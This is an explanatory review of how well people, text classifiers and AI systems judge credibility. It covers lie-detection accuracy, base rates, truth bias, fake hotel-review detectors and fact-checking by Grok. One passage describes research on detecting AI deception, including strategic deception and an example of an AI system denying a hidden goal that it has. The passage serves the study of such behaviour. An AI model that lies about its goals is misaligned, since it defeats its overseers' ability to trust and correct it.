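# Can AI systems judge credibility, and should they be trusted to?

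## What judging credibility means and how it is scored

A credibility judgment is a verdict on whether a speaker is honest, a claim is true or a source is reliable. Police officers, insurers and newspaper readers make such judgments, and people now ask artificial intelligence (AI) systems to make them too. On the social network X, users reply to a post to ask Grok, the platform's AI assistant, whether the post is true. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted more than 1.5 million such requests in English to Grok and a rival assistant, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. Psychologists and computer scientists build programs meant to tell lies from truths in witness statements, interviews and hotel reviews. AI developers also want programs that detect when AI systems lie.

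These examples involve four different questions: is this person lying, is this claim true, is this source reliable, and is this AI lying? The answers can differ even for a single sentence, and a system that handles one question well may handle another badly.

### Four questions

Philosophers have no agreed definition of a lie. The most widely accepted one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), has four parts: the liar makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. Under this definition, the statement doesn't have to be false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story "The Wall", a prisoner tries to protect a comrade by telling the guards that the man is hiding in the cemetery, which the prisoner believes is untrue. The comrade happens to be there and the guards catch him,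 so the prisoner lied even though his statement was true. More often, people say something false without lying, as when a politician sincerely but mistakenly announces that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction.

People can also deceive with true statements. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week. She answers, correctly, that he has had mononucleosis for two weeks, but leaves out that she had a date with him the night before. On the usual definition, Mary has misled John without lying, though some philosophers would call her answer a lie. Anyone who builds a lie detector has to decide whether to count answers like hers as lies.

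These cases are all difficult because lying depends on what the speaker believes and intends, which an outsider usually cannot check. Camera footage may prove that a suspect was not at home on Tuesday without showing whether he lied about it or misremembered. Speakers themselves may be unsure whether they are lying. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of lie-detector tests for the US government, points out that employees asked a vague question about whether they ever revealed classified information may believe they are lying when their answer is factually true, or believe they are telling the truth when it is false.

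A person can check a claim against documents, statistics or photographs without considering the speaker's state of mind. That makes the question easier to settle, but the answer is not always yes or no. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) sorted Grok's replies about posts on X and found that one post in five had received a mixed verdict.

Reliability describes a source's record over time. Much of the research measures it using ratings from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists score news sites from 0 to 100. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) defines reliability by these ratings, with one score for each web domain, and *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) compares AI systems' own ratings of news outlets with NewsGuard's. Such comparisons treat an AI system as correct when it agrees with the journalists. A site's score also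 doesn't establish whether a particular article is accurate, since good newspapers make mistakes and bad ones publish some accurate reports. For much the same reason, NATO intelligence officers grade the source and the information separately, so that a source's good reputation does not raise the grade of a doubtful report.

An AI can state a falsehood because it learned a wrong fact in training or because it made something up, which researchers call hallucination. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind separate such errors from strategic deception, which they define as systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. To call an answer strategically deceptive, a researcher has to make claims about the system's beliefs and goals. Smith and colleagues think this is difficult at best, and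 that for current systems there may be no fact of the matter.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, choose a narrower target, the knowing falsehood, which is a statement the system believes to be false, whatever its purpose in making it. They accept three kinds of evidence about what the system believes. The conversation may plainly establish the fact, as when a software tool has just returned the correct figure; the system may give the true answer once the researcher removes the pressure to lie; or its training may have required it to absorb the fact. In their most telling example, two AI systems give the same denial of a hidden goal, but only one has that goal. Only that system is lying, and nobody could tell which one it is from the answers alone. A knowing falsehood can also turn out to be true, as it did for Sartre's prisoner.

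Researchers mostly study these questions separately. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) covers 25 years of work on automatic lie detection in text but excludes fake news and deception by AI as separate fields. A success rate from one field is therefore weak evidence about another.

### Prompted models and trained classifiers

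A language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions and follow instructions in plain language. A prompted language model receives a statement and a request for a verdict, without having been trained for that task. Researchers call the test zero-shot if the request includes no worked examples and few-shot if it includes some.

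To build a trained classifier, researchers collect statements labelled true or deceptive, convert the text into numbers (such as counts of certain kinds of word), and fit a program that maps the numbers to the labels. They then run the program on new statements. A classifier fitted to hotel reviews may have learned nothing that helps it judge alibis. Training a language model further on labelled lies and truths, known as fine-tuning, also produces a trained classifier, but simply asking the model for its opinion does not.

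### Accuracy and bias

To score any judge of credibility, AI or human, researchers need ground truth, which means knowing independently which statements are true. Ground truth is scarce for lies. Of the 289 reports that Loconte and colleagues reviewed, only 12.46% used statements that somebody could fully verify, such as descriptions of an object or a video. In another 38.06%, the experimenters typically told participants to lie or be truthful and trusted them to comply. About a quarter inferred the labels, for example from a court's decision or from human raters' impressions. Scores based on these inferred labels partly measure agreement with a court or rater that may have been wrong.

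The basic measures compare a judge's verdicts with the ground truth. Truth accuracy is the share of true statements that the judge calls true, and lie accuracy is the share of lies that the judge calls lies. Overall accuracy is the share of all statements the judge gets right. Balanced accuracy is the unweighted average of truth accuracy and lie accuracy, and its chance level is 50%. The same measures work for claims and for AI systems, with falsehoods replacing lies where nobody's honesty is at issue.

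Consider a judge who calls everything true. On a test with equal numbers of truths and lies this judge scores 50%, the same as someone tossing a coin, and catches no liars at all. What gives the habit away is truth bias, the tendency to judge statements true whatever they are. Researchers measure it as the share of all statements that the judge calls true. When half the statements are true, 50% is neutral, and a figure below that shows lie bias, the opposite tendency. (The neutral point moves with the test. If 96% of the statements are true, a perfect judge will call 96% of them true.)

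Accuracy and bias can vary almost independently. On an evenly split test, a judge with 55% accuracy who calls 88% of statements true correctly identifies about 93% of the truths and 17% of the lies. Another judge with the same accuracy who calls only 32% of statements true correctly identifies 37% of the truths and 73% of the lies. The two judges would therefore suit different purposes.

The bias figures in that example are close to real ones. Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, had four language models judge 700 statements under the guidance of seven theories of deception. Overall, the models were right 54.6% of the time, about the same as the human average of 54%. Depending on the theory, accuracy ranged only from 50.9% to 58.8%, but the share of statements judged true ranged from 32.2% to 88.1%. The theories mostly changed how readily the models judged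 statements to be lies, and did little for their ability to tell lies from truths.

Overall accuracy has a further weakness, which is that it depends on the mixture of statements in the test. The communication researcher Timothy Levine gives the relation, which he worked out with Hee Sun Park:

overall accuracy = (truth accuracy × share of truths) + (lie accuracy × share of lies)

A judge who correctly identifies 75% of truths and 35% of lies scores 55% overall when half the statements are lies. With no change in skill, the same judge would score 71% if one statement in ten were a lie, and 39% if nine in ten were. Levine, Clare and colleagues varied the proportion of lies in three experiments in *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, and each time overall accuracy rose linearly with the share of honest messages. Balanced accuracy does not change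 with the proportion of lies, provided the judge's accuracy on truths and on lies stays the same.

### Base rates

The base rate is the share of statements in a setting that are lies or falsehoods. Experimenters usually set it at half; *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025), a reanalysis of an earlier synthesis of human lie-detection studies, calls the even split ubiquitous. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) describe lying in ordinary life as quite rare and mostly done by a few prolific liars. According to one prominent theory, this is why people assume honesty until something makes them suspicious.

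Suppose a judge correctly identifies 75% of lies and 75% of truths, which is far better than people do unaided. The judge sees 1,000 statements, of which 40 are lies.

| | Judge says "lie" | Judge says "true" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| True statements | 240 | 720 | 960 |
| Total | 270 | 730 | 1,000 |

The judge catches 30 liars and accuses 240 honest people. Only 30 of the 270 accusations are right, or 11%. Had half the statements been lies, 75% of the accusations would have been right. The general formula, which follows from Bayes' theorem, is:

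share of accusations that are right = (lie accuracy × base rate) ÷ [(lie accuracy × base rate) + (1 − truth accuracy) × (1 − base rate)]

A judge who says "true" every time gets 96% of these statements right, while the judge who is trying gets 75%. Balanced accuracy puts the second judge ahead, with 75% to the first judge's 50%. Loconte and colleagues estimate that on datasets where nine in ten statements belong to the same class, the average classifier reaches 83.6% accuracy, which is also lower than the 90% it would get by always naming the larger class.

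The verdicts of the judge in the table are still informative. A statement has a 4% chance of being a lie before the verdict, 11% after an accusation, and 1.4% after a clearance. That might be enough to decide whose story to look into, but it is a poor basis for punishing anyone. For at least half of the accusations to be right, the judge would have to catch the same 30 liars while accusing no more than 30 of the 960 honest people, which is a truth accuracy of about 97%.

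Many detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which it counts as a lie. With a higher threshold, fewer honest people are accused but more liars pass. Researchers therefore often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC or AUROC), which covers all thresholds at once. It is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen truth, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Even a detector with a high AUC can accuse many honest people or miss most liars, depending on the threshold. The National Research Council imagined 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies, and a polygraph with an accuracy index of 0.90 on this scale, which is better than it expected of real ones. A threshold low enough to catch eight of the spies also flags 1,598 loyal employees. A stricter threshold flags only 39 loyal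 employees but misses eight spies.

Better accuracy helps, but the base rate matters more in the council's calculations. The council took a weaker test, with an index of 0.80, and set it to catch half of the liars. It calculated that a person who fails this test has an 81% chance of being deceptive in a group of criminal suspects where half are guilty, but only a 0.4% chance in a group of employees where one in 1,000 is deceptive. The choice of threshold then depends on how bad it is to miss a spy and how bad it is to ruin an innocent person's career, which accuracy figures don't measure. *Advancing the Assessment of Automated Deception Detection Systems* notes that many papers presenting new detectors leave out both the base rate and the harm from each kind of error.

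The base rate for claims also depends on who chooses what to check. Wack and Warren report that only 11% of articles by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, give a verdict of "true" or "mostly true", compared with 29% of those by Snopes, another fact-checker. Of the posts that X users asked Grok about and that it judged either true or false, it judged 51.4% true, though its verdicts may be wrong. An AI system that never answered "true" would lose little when scored against PolitiFact's archive, but it would contradict about half of Grok's verdicts on those posts.

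## How well people detect lies

People are right about 54% of the time when they judge on the spot, from watching or listening to a stranger, whether that person is lying. Bond and DePaulo (2006) calculated this figure in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* from the results of 206 documents, dated between 1941 and 2005, in which 24,483 judges assessed statements by 4,435 speakers. In a typical study, 41 people, usually college students, each judged 16 statements lasting just under a minute. Half of the statements were normally lies.

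The judges recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. They called about 56% of all statements true, a mild truth bias.

Bond and DePaulo wanted to measure how well people judge strangers unaided, so they excluded judges who knew the speaker, had been trained, or had been told how to detect deception or what to attend to. They also excluded judges who had special aids, such as polygraph records, behaviour coded from repeated viewings of a tape, or Criterion-Based Content Analysis, in which raters check a statement against a list of features thought to be typical of real memories. The 54% therefore measures people's accuracy when they only briefly see or hear a stranger.

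Within those limits, the result is stable across studies. Accuracy fell between 50% and 58% in half of the samples, and the extremes, 31% and 73%, look like the random variation expected from small studies. Bond and DePaulo therefore distrust occasional reports of 70% accuracy. Such scores come from tests with few statements and appear for only some of the judges or on some of the tests. Studies differed more in how suspicious the judges were than in how accurate they were. In studies where judges caught more lies, they also tended to disbelieve more truths.

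What the judges could see or hear made some difference. With silent video they were right 50.5% of the time, with sound alone 53.0%, and with both 54.0%. In experiments that compared the formats directly, people who read a transcript did better than people who watched silent video, and about as well as people who could hear the speaker. Whatever useful information there was seems to have been mostly in the words. (*Verbal Deception and the Model Statement as a Lie Detection Tool* puts the gap much higher, at 52% accuracy for seeing and 63% for hearing, but those two numbers match Bond and DePaulo's adjusted shares of statements judged true, not their accuracy figures.)

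### Professionals, talent and confidence

Police officers, judges, psychiatrists and auditors detect lies no better than anyone else. In 20 comparisons where professionals and laypeople judged the same statements, Bond and DePaulo found a negligible difference in favour of the laypeople. Across all the studies, professionals averaged 54.5% accuracy and laypeople 53.3%, but this lead disappeared after adjustment for differences between the studies. Professionals were a little more sceptical, judging 52% of statements to be true, compared with 56% for laypeople.

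Some researchers have reported that certain groups, including Secret Service agents, are unusually good at detecting lies. Critics have called those results a statistical fluke, according to *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection*. Someone who is good at detecting lies should also do well when judging other speakers, but this generally doesn't happen. In *It's the deceiver, not the receiver*, people in two German cities watched videos of the same ten speakers and were 55.7% accurate on average. Their individual scores were too unreliable to rank them by ability, but the speakers differed reliably in how believable they seemed and how easily others could tell whether they were lying.

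In *Deception and Deception Detection*, Levine uses such differences between speakers to explain the 54%. He thinks a few people are terrible liars who usually give themselves away, while most lie well enough that judges can only guess. By a rough calculation, if judges always caught one liar in six and guessed evenly about everybody else, overall accuracy would rise from 50% to 54%. Levine also finds that some people come across as honest and others don't, and that this has little to do with whether they are telling the truth.

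People's confidence in their judgments about whether someone is lying has almost no relation to their accuracy. DePaulo, Charlton and colleagues (1997) combined 18 samples in *The accuracy-confidence correlation in the detection of deception* and found an average correlation of 0.04 between confidence and accuracy, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. People were more confident when they were inclined to call statements true, whether or not the statements were true, and when they had a closer relationship with the speaker.

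### Wrong cues or weak cues

A 2003 synthesis of 120 studies found that most of the 158 behaviours it examined have little or no connection with lying, and that looking away is not a valid sign of it. Yet people asked how to spot a liar usually say that liars avoid eye contact, which was the most common answer in 51 of the 58 countries covered by one survey.

People may fail to detect lies because they look for the wrong cues, or because there is hardly anything to look for, in which case even a judge with perfect knowledge of the cues would fail. Teaching people the right cues can help only in the first case. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, tested the two explanations against each other in four meta-analyses.

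Research on lie detection has used the lens model, a framework from the psychologist Egon Brunswik. In this model, a person can't observe honesty directly and has to infer it from cues, much as a doctor infers an illness from symptoms. For each cue, researchers can measure how strongly it correlates with actual lying and with being judged a liar. The amount of detail in a statement, for example, has a correlation of −0.20 with lying and −0.37 with being judged a liar. Liars tend to give less detail, but people treat a lack of detail as stronger evidence of lying than it is.

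Hartwig and Bond examined 66 cues to see which ones predicted judges' verdicts. Eye contact correlated only weakly with judgments that a speaker was lying (−0.15). Seeming incompetent (0.59) or ambivalent (0.49) correlated far more strongly. People's accounts of how they detect lies are therefore a poor guide to how they do it.

Hartwig and Bond compared how strongly 57 cues were correlated with people's judgments that someone was lying and with actual lying. The two sets of correlations were themselves correlated at 0.59, and at 0.72 in 25 samples where researchers had measured both in the same study. Hartwig and Bond found no cue that people reliably interpreted in the wrong direction. The typical mistake was to treat a weak cue as a strong one.

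The last meta-analysis combined several cues at once and split accuracy into three parts:

accuracy = (how well cues predict lying) × (how well cues predict verdicts) × (match between the two predictions)

0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

Accuracy here is the correlation between being judged a liar and being one. Suppose one formula uses the cues to predict who is lying, and another uses them to predict whom the judges will accuse. The final term, 0.93, is the correlation between the two sets of predictions. If people detected lies poorly because they relied on the wrong cues, this number should be low, but it is the highest of the three.

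By the same equation, a perfect match would raise accuracy only from 0.21 to 0.23. If judges also applied the cues with perfect consistency, it would reach 0.36. Better cues would help more. In lens-model studies of other kinds of judgment, cues predict the truth with an average correlation of 0.80. If lying were that predictable, the same imperfect judges would score about 0.47.

Hartwig and Bond calculated the 0.93 from the other numbers rather than measuring it directly, assuming that the errors of the two formulas are unrelated. If those errors are correlated as strongly as in other fields, the match falls to between 0.73 and 0.86, and the weakness of the cues is still the main limit on accuracy. In *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, Levine (2022) objects that cues occur together, so that a nervous speaker also fidgets and hesitates, and that the lens model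 risks treating them as independent. This is a fair criticism of the cue-by-cue comparisons, but it has less force against the final meta-analysis, which uses formulas that weigh several cues together.

Training improves people's ability to detect lies only slightly. Levine (2018), in *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research*, reviews three meta-analyses of training and puts the typical gain in accuracy at four or five percentage points. Much of that gain seems to come from people becoming more suspicious. In one set of results, accuracy rose from 49% to 55% for lies but fell from 58% to 56% for truths. In an experiment by Levine and colleagues, people scored 58% after learning cues that distinguished the lies from the truths in the test videos, 56% after learning useless cues, and 50% with no training.

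Estimates of how strongly cues distinguish liars from truth tellers have shrunk as evidence has accumulated. A synthesis in 1981 put the difference in vocal pitch at 2.26 standard deviations. By 2003, the estimate was 0.21. Single studies still find strong cues, and a formula combining the cues in one study correctly sorts 67.9% of that study's statements on average. But the useful cues change from one study to the next and sometimes reverse. In an earlier version of the training experiment, people who learned four cues supported by previous research did worst, because three of the four were reversed in the videos used. Levine blames overfitting, which happens when a formula fits chance patterns in the statements it was built on and then fails on new ones.

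### The truth default

Unlike people in ordinary conversation, the judges in all of these experiments were asked whether someone was lying. In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, Levine argues that people normally believe what they hear without considering that it might be false, and start to doubt only when something triggers suspicion. He considers this sensible, because most people are honest most of the time and communication would break down if listeners had to verify everything, even though it means they are occasionally deceived.

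The truth default differs from truth bias, which persists even after somebody has raised the possibility of a lie. In Levine's first experiment on the subject, which he ran as a graduate student, participants he had made highly suspicious still leaned towards belief. He reports never having seen a lie bias in his own data.

If the theory is right, laboratory results overstate how well people detect lies. *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, a commentary written from the theory's point of view, points out that merely asking about honesty brings deception to mind. Without such a prompt, it argues, people's accuracy at catching lies in real time approaches zero. Bond and DePaulo's 47% would then be the rate for people who are already on guard.

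Other psychologists explain the same bias differently. Stel and van Dijk (2021), in *Response*, favour the view that people use reliable cues when they have them and otherwise make an educated guess, because most communication is honest. They expected distrust to make people think more consciously and so judge less accurately. In their experiments, people in a distrustful setting did judge both lies and truths less accurately. Defenders of the truth default reply that suspicion is useful where lying is common or dangerous, provided people apply it to the content of what someone says. Both sides agree that it is reasonable to believe people when most of them are honest.

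Because of truth bias, people judge truths more accurately than lies, which Levine calls the veracity effect. Bond and DePaulo estimate that people would be right about 60% of the time where almost nobody lies and about 48% where almost everybody does. Those estimates assume that people are equally suspicious everywhere. Bond and DePaulo doubt this, because people have some idea of where to expect lies, and liars who can choose where to lie will go where others are trusting.

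Almost none of the evidence comes from such lopsided settings. Of the 384 samples that Bond and DePaulo analysed, 343 judged exactly as many lies as truths. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses their data from the perspective of truth-default theory and examines the implications of these 50–50 designs. An even split is a good test of whether people can tell lies from truths at all, but it penalises a tendency to believe others that serves them well in daily life.

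### What raises accuracy

*Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical That Indirect or Unconscious Lie Detection Is Superior to Direct Deception Detection* lists the conditions under which the 54% accuracy rate holds. People judge in real time, lies and truths are equally likely, and the judges must rely on the speaker's behaviour alone, without using evidence, motives, or the content of what the speaker says. More than two dozen experiments since 2006 have relaxed these conditions and reported much better results.

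Interviewers can try to make the cues to lying stronger. Lying may take more mental effort than telling the truth, so one method is to make the interview more mentally demanding. In one experiment that Hartwig and Bond describe, people told their story in reverse order. The differences between liars and truth tellers grew, and observers judged them more accurately. Another method uses memory aids from a technique for interviewing witnesses. These help honest people recall more, while liars have to invent more or hold back.

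Interviewers can also expose lies by withholding evidence at first. Hartwig and three colleagues had liars and truth tellers handle a briefcase, from which the liars stole a wallet. When interviewers began by saying they had found the person's fingerprints on the briefcase, everyone offered a plausible explanation, such as having moved it while looking for something, and observers could not tell the true denials from the false ones. When interviewers instead asked whether the person had seen or touched a briefcase, without first mentioning the fingerprints, many of the liars contradicted the evidence by saying they had never been near it.

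Questioning someone doesn't by itself help observers detect lies. Levine describes a "probing effect", in which observers who see someone answer questions become more inclined to believe that person but no more accurate. To improve accuracy, the questions have to draw out information that observers can check or weigh.

Levine reports a randomised trial by Thomas Ormerod and Coral Dando at international airports. Security agents received two weeks of training either in spotting suspicious behaviour or in questioning passengers and attending to what they said. They then screened mock passengers who had false stories. The agents who watched for suspicious behaviour caught 3% of them, and those who questioned passengers caught about two-thirds. These figures are rates of lie accuracy, the share of lies detected, so they don't measure how many honest travellers each method would inconvenience.

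Attention to detail helps because honest people tend to tell everything, while liars keep their stories simple and leave out whatever might incriminate them, according to *Verbal Deception and the Model Statement as a Lie Detection Tool*. Behaviour reveals little because both groups try to look calm. But an honest person with a poor memory may also give few details. Levine says that he has no visual memory and could not give a visually detailed account of something he really saw, so anyone who counted his details might take him for a liar. He would rather have interviewers consider what each detail means, whether it fits with what else they know, and whether they can check it. This requires background knowledge, so he advises them to investigate before they interview.

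When researchers ask people about a lie they discovered in everyday life, they usually say they learned the truth days, weeks or months later, from physical evidence, another person or a confession. They seldom mention the liar's manner. Knowledge also helps people resist fraud. In a survey summarised in *Contextualizing interviews to detect verbal cues to truths and deceit*, people who had nearly fallen for a scam credited their knowledge of fraud in about half of the cases.

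### From human judges to machines

Machines are not necessarily limited to accuracy near 54%, but a program that sees only what the judges in these experiments saw may be. If a liar's words and face don't differ from an honest person's, more computing power won't help the program tell them apart. People score 50.5% on silent video, the same material used by a program that reads expressions from it.

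A program could still detect lies better than the average person. Hartwig and Bond's 0.36 covers only the cues that researchers had thought to measure, combined in fairly simple formulas. A program might find unmeasured patterns in the wording, or apply weak cues more consistently than people do. It can also learn from thousands of labelled examples, whereas Bond and DePaulo deliberately left out judges with training. Trained text classifiers average about 74% accuracy in published tests, and their training may explain part of their lead over people. Some of the lead may also come from overfitting, a particular danger for a program that can pick up any regularity in its data. To check for this, researchers have to test the program on speakers and subjects that were not in its training data.

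Unlike the people in these studies, a machine with access to outside evidence might compare an alibi with phone records or travel bookings. The weakness of behavioural cues would then matter much less, but the machine would be checking the claim rather than the speaker's honesty.

There is no reason to assume that machines share the human truth default, the tendency to believe what others say. People may have this tendency because most of the people they have dealt with were honest. Markowitz and Levine found that how often a language model calls statements true can vary widely with its instructions, so researchers have to measure this separately for each model and each way of asking. The people who receive a machine's answers also have a truth default. Levine's essay *Automated Trust* (2026) begins with students who used references that an AI had made up.

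## Text classifiers trained to detect lies

A trained text classifier usually has only the wording of a statement, with no outside evidence to check it against. Its main possible advantage over a person is its training on labelled examples.

### How researchers build one

The best-known example is a detector of fake hotel reviews. In *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011) built it in four steps that are still typical of the field.

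Ott and colleagues first collected 800 labelled reviews of the 20 most popular hotels in Chicago, 400 fake and 400 real. For the fakes, they paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, one dollar per review. They asked each worker to imagine working in the hotel's marketing department for a boss who wanted a realistic, flattering review that seemed to come from a customer. The real reviews were five-star reviews from the travel site TripAdvisor. The researchers left out first-time reviewers, whom they thought more likely to be frauds, and picked 400 reviews similar in length to the fakes.

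Next, the researchers turned the texts into numbers in three ways. The first counted parts of speech, such as nouns and pronouns. The second used Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that sorts about 4,500 keywords into 80 categories, such as family, money and positive emotion. The third counted words and short sequences of words, without relying on a theory of lying. Many later researchers instead use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

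The third step was to fit a model. Theirs gives every word or category a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight of word 1 × its frequency) + (weight of word 2 × its frequency) + … + a constant

A review with a positive score is classified as real, and one with a negative score as fake. Training adjusts the weights to put the labelled reviews on the correct side of zero. Suppose, hypothetically, that "bathroom" has a weight of 0.4, "husband" has −0.6, and the constant is 0.1. A review that contains each word once and no other weighted words scores −0.1, so it is classified as fake. In the actual model, "bathroom", "small", "floor" and "location" were among the strongest signs of a real review, and "husband", "vacation", "luxury" and "Chicago" were among the strongest signs of a fake.

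Finally, they used cross-validation to test the model on reviews it had not seen. They divided the hotels into five groups of four, fitted the model on four groups, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until every group had been the test group. Accuracy was 73.0% with parts of speech, 76.8% with LIWC categories, and 89.6% with single words and word pairs. Adding LIWC categories to the words and pairs raised accuracy only to 89.8%. Three students who read 160 of the same reviews scored between 53.1% and 61.9%.

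The word counts may have worked best because signs of lying depend on the situation. Earlier research had linked lying to negative emotion and to using "I" less, supposedly because liars distance themselves from what they say. The fake reviews expressed more positive emotion and used "I" more. Ott and colleagues suggest that the writers were trying to praise the hotel and convince readers that they had been there.

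### Average accuracy after 25 years

The 2026 meta-analysis by Loconte and colleagues covers 289 reports and 6,136 models. The researchers had enough information to analyse 3,653 of the models, from 161 reports and 97 datasets. Pooled accuracy was 74.4% (95% confidence interval 71.2% to 77.4%). The estimate applies to an even split of truths and lies, so chance is 50%.

The narrow interval shows only that the average is fairly certain. Results differed greatly between studies, and sampling error could not explain 99.6% of the variation. The average is therefore a poor guide to how any particular classifier will perform.

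Loconte and colleagues also estimated how accuracy varied with the design of a study, holding its other features constant.

| Feature of the study | Compared with | Difference in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants told to lie or be honest, with no way to check each statement | Statements that somebody can verify | +5.7 |
| Labels inferred from plausible evidence, such as a court's decision | Statements that somebody can verify | −5.2 |
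| Online experiment | Offline experiment | +18.5 |
| Test on a different dataset | Cross-validation within one dataset | −4.7 |
| Embeddings | Counts of linguistic features, such as LIWC categories | +1.5 |
| Transformer-based model, such as BERT | Simpler statistical model | +3.5 |
| Large language model | Simpler statistical model | −1.2 |

The choice of data generally mattered more than the choice of model. BERT and its relatives had the largest lead of any type of model, but it was only 3.5 points. These neural networks have already learned from a large amount of text, and researchers usually fine-tune them on labelled lies and truths. Simple word counts did slightly better than embeddings. Large language models did slightly worse than much older methods, but researchers had mostly prompted them without any training for the task, so this result doesn't show what they could do after fine-tuning.

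The differences between kinds of data are harder to interpret. Loconte and colleagues suggest that online experiments score higher because they supply more examples to learn from. Telling people to lie or be honest may also separate liars from truth-tellers unusually cleanly. But only about an eighth of the reports used fully verifiable statements. In the rest, some labels are probably wrong, because people told to lie often borrow from real experiences and people told to be honest may add false details.

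Some of the estimates are not believable. For labels inferred from weak evidence, such as readers' impressions, the analysis predicts an accuracy of 12.8%. Reversing the answers of a classifier that was wrong so often would make it highly accurate. Loconte and colleagues warn that nearly all such labels come from texts found online, so their analysis cannot separate the effect of the labels from that of the source.

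### Unbalanced data

When 60% of the texts belonged to one class, the average classifier's predicted accuracy was 77.0%, compared with 60% for always guessing the more common class. When 90% belonged to one class, the classifier's predicted accuracy was 83.6%, below the 90% from always guessing that class.

When most statements are honest, a classifier with some skill can still be less accurate than simply labeling every statement honest. Suppose 900 of 1,000 statements are honest. Labeling them all honest gives 900 correct answers. Each time a classifier labels a statement a lie, it gains one correct answer if it is right and loses one if it is wrong, so it is more accurate overall only if more than half of the statements it labels as lies are lies. A classifier that correctly identifies 84% of the lies and 84% of the honest statements flags 84 lies but also 144 honest statements. It gets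 840 answers right, 60 fewer than labeling everything honest.

A classifier could avoid this loss by requiring much stronger evidence before it named the rarer class. Loconte and colleagues say that the models "underexploit" the imbalance, but they don't establish why. One possible reason is that researchers often deliberately balance the classes during training, because a lie detector that almost never reports a lie is useless. In the example, the classifier has a balanced accuracy of 84%, against 50% for constant guessing, so the comparison shows a weakness in overall accuracy as a measure more than in the classifiers.

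### Detecting where a text came from

The hotel reviews became the field's most reused data, appearing in 74 of the 289 reports in the meta-analysis. A later extension added 800 negative reviews. According to *Deception detection in text and its relation to the cultural dimension* (2021), the fake ones again came from Mechanical Turk and the real ones from six travel and review sites, including Expedia and Yelp.

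In both versions, paid crowdworkers wrote every fake review, and every real one came from a public website. A model can therefore sort the reviews using any difference between the two groups of writers, even one unrelated to honesty. For instance, most of the crowdworkers had probably never stayed at the hotel, and they were writing for a dollar rather than to help other travellers.

In *Confounds and overestimations in fake review detection*, Soldner, Kleinberg and Johnson (2022) measured how much such differences matter. They asked smartphone owners to review the phones they liked most and least, either honestly or by claiming the opposite of their real opinion. Other participants wrote fake reviews of phones they had never owned. The researchers then collected Amazon reviews from verified buyers, matched as far as possible by phone and star rating.

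When phone owners wrote both the honest and the fake reviews, the classifier was right about 60% of the time for positive reviews and 70% for negative ones. Accuracy was 66–74% when the fakes came from people who didn't own the phone. It rose to 84–87% when phone owners wrote the fakes but the real reviews came from Amazon. With both differences present, as in the hotel data, accuracy was about 88%, close to the result Ott and colleagues had reported.

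Another comparison suggests that the classifier relied mostly on where the reviews came from. It could tell participants' reviews from Amazon's about equally well whether the participants were honest or lying. In positive reviews, even honest participants used the words "smartphone" and "camera" more than Amazon customers did. Those two words became leading signs of deception when the fake reviews came from participants and the real ones from Amazon. However, sellers can get around Amazon's checks on buyers, so some of the supposedly real reviews may have been fake, which would make honesty look harder to detect than it is.

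Soldner and colleagues also describe two earlier studies that cast doubt on using crowdworkers' fake reviews to train classifiers. In one, a classifier had some success with reviews of hotels and products that the writers didn't know, but did no better than chance when people lied about ones they did know. The other found that crowdworkers' fake book reviews differed from fake Amazon reviews that journalists had exposed. A program trained on crowdworkers' reviews may therefore miss the fakes that companies buy.

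Loconte and colleagues acknowledge that the hotel data may have inflated results, but they do not list this among their reasons for excluding models from the average. The hotel data could also account for much of the apparent advantage of online data in their comparison of data sources. Among the larger categories, predicted accuracy was highest, at 84.7%, for online studies in which researchers did not fully control who lied and who told the truth. The median dataset in that category had 1,600 statements, the same number as the extended hotel set.

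### Moving to a new setting

A classifier that has learned about deception in general should also work on kinds of statements it wasn't trained on. Only 23.96% of the models in the meta-analysis were tested on a separate dataset. Their accuracy fell by an average of 4.7 points, but some individual studies found a much larger drop.

In *Verbal lie detection using Large Language Models* (2023), Loconte, Russo and colleagues trained the language model FLAN-T5 to detect lies about personal opinions, memories and plans. The later meta-analysis cites this work as an example of accuracy falling to chance when a classifier trained on one topic, such as opinions, is tested on another, such as intentions.

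Classifiers seem to do better on a second dataset when it resembles the one they were trained on. In *UNIDECOR* (2023), Velutharambath and Klinger trained a model on each of several datasets and tested it on the others. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a classifier catches most of the lies and most of the texts it flags are lies. A model trained on the hotel reviews scored 0.76 on another set of reviews, and a model trained on that set scored 0.66 on the hotel reviews. The lowest scores, 0, involved messages from online games. The researchers attribute them to very long texts in one set of messages and a shortage of lies in the other, so those scores may not reflect differences in how people lie. If many studies in the meta-analysis chose a second dataset much like the first, that would explain why the average loss was so small.

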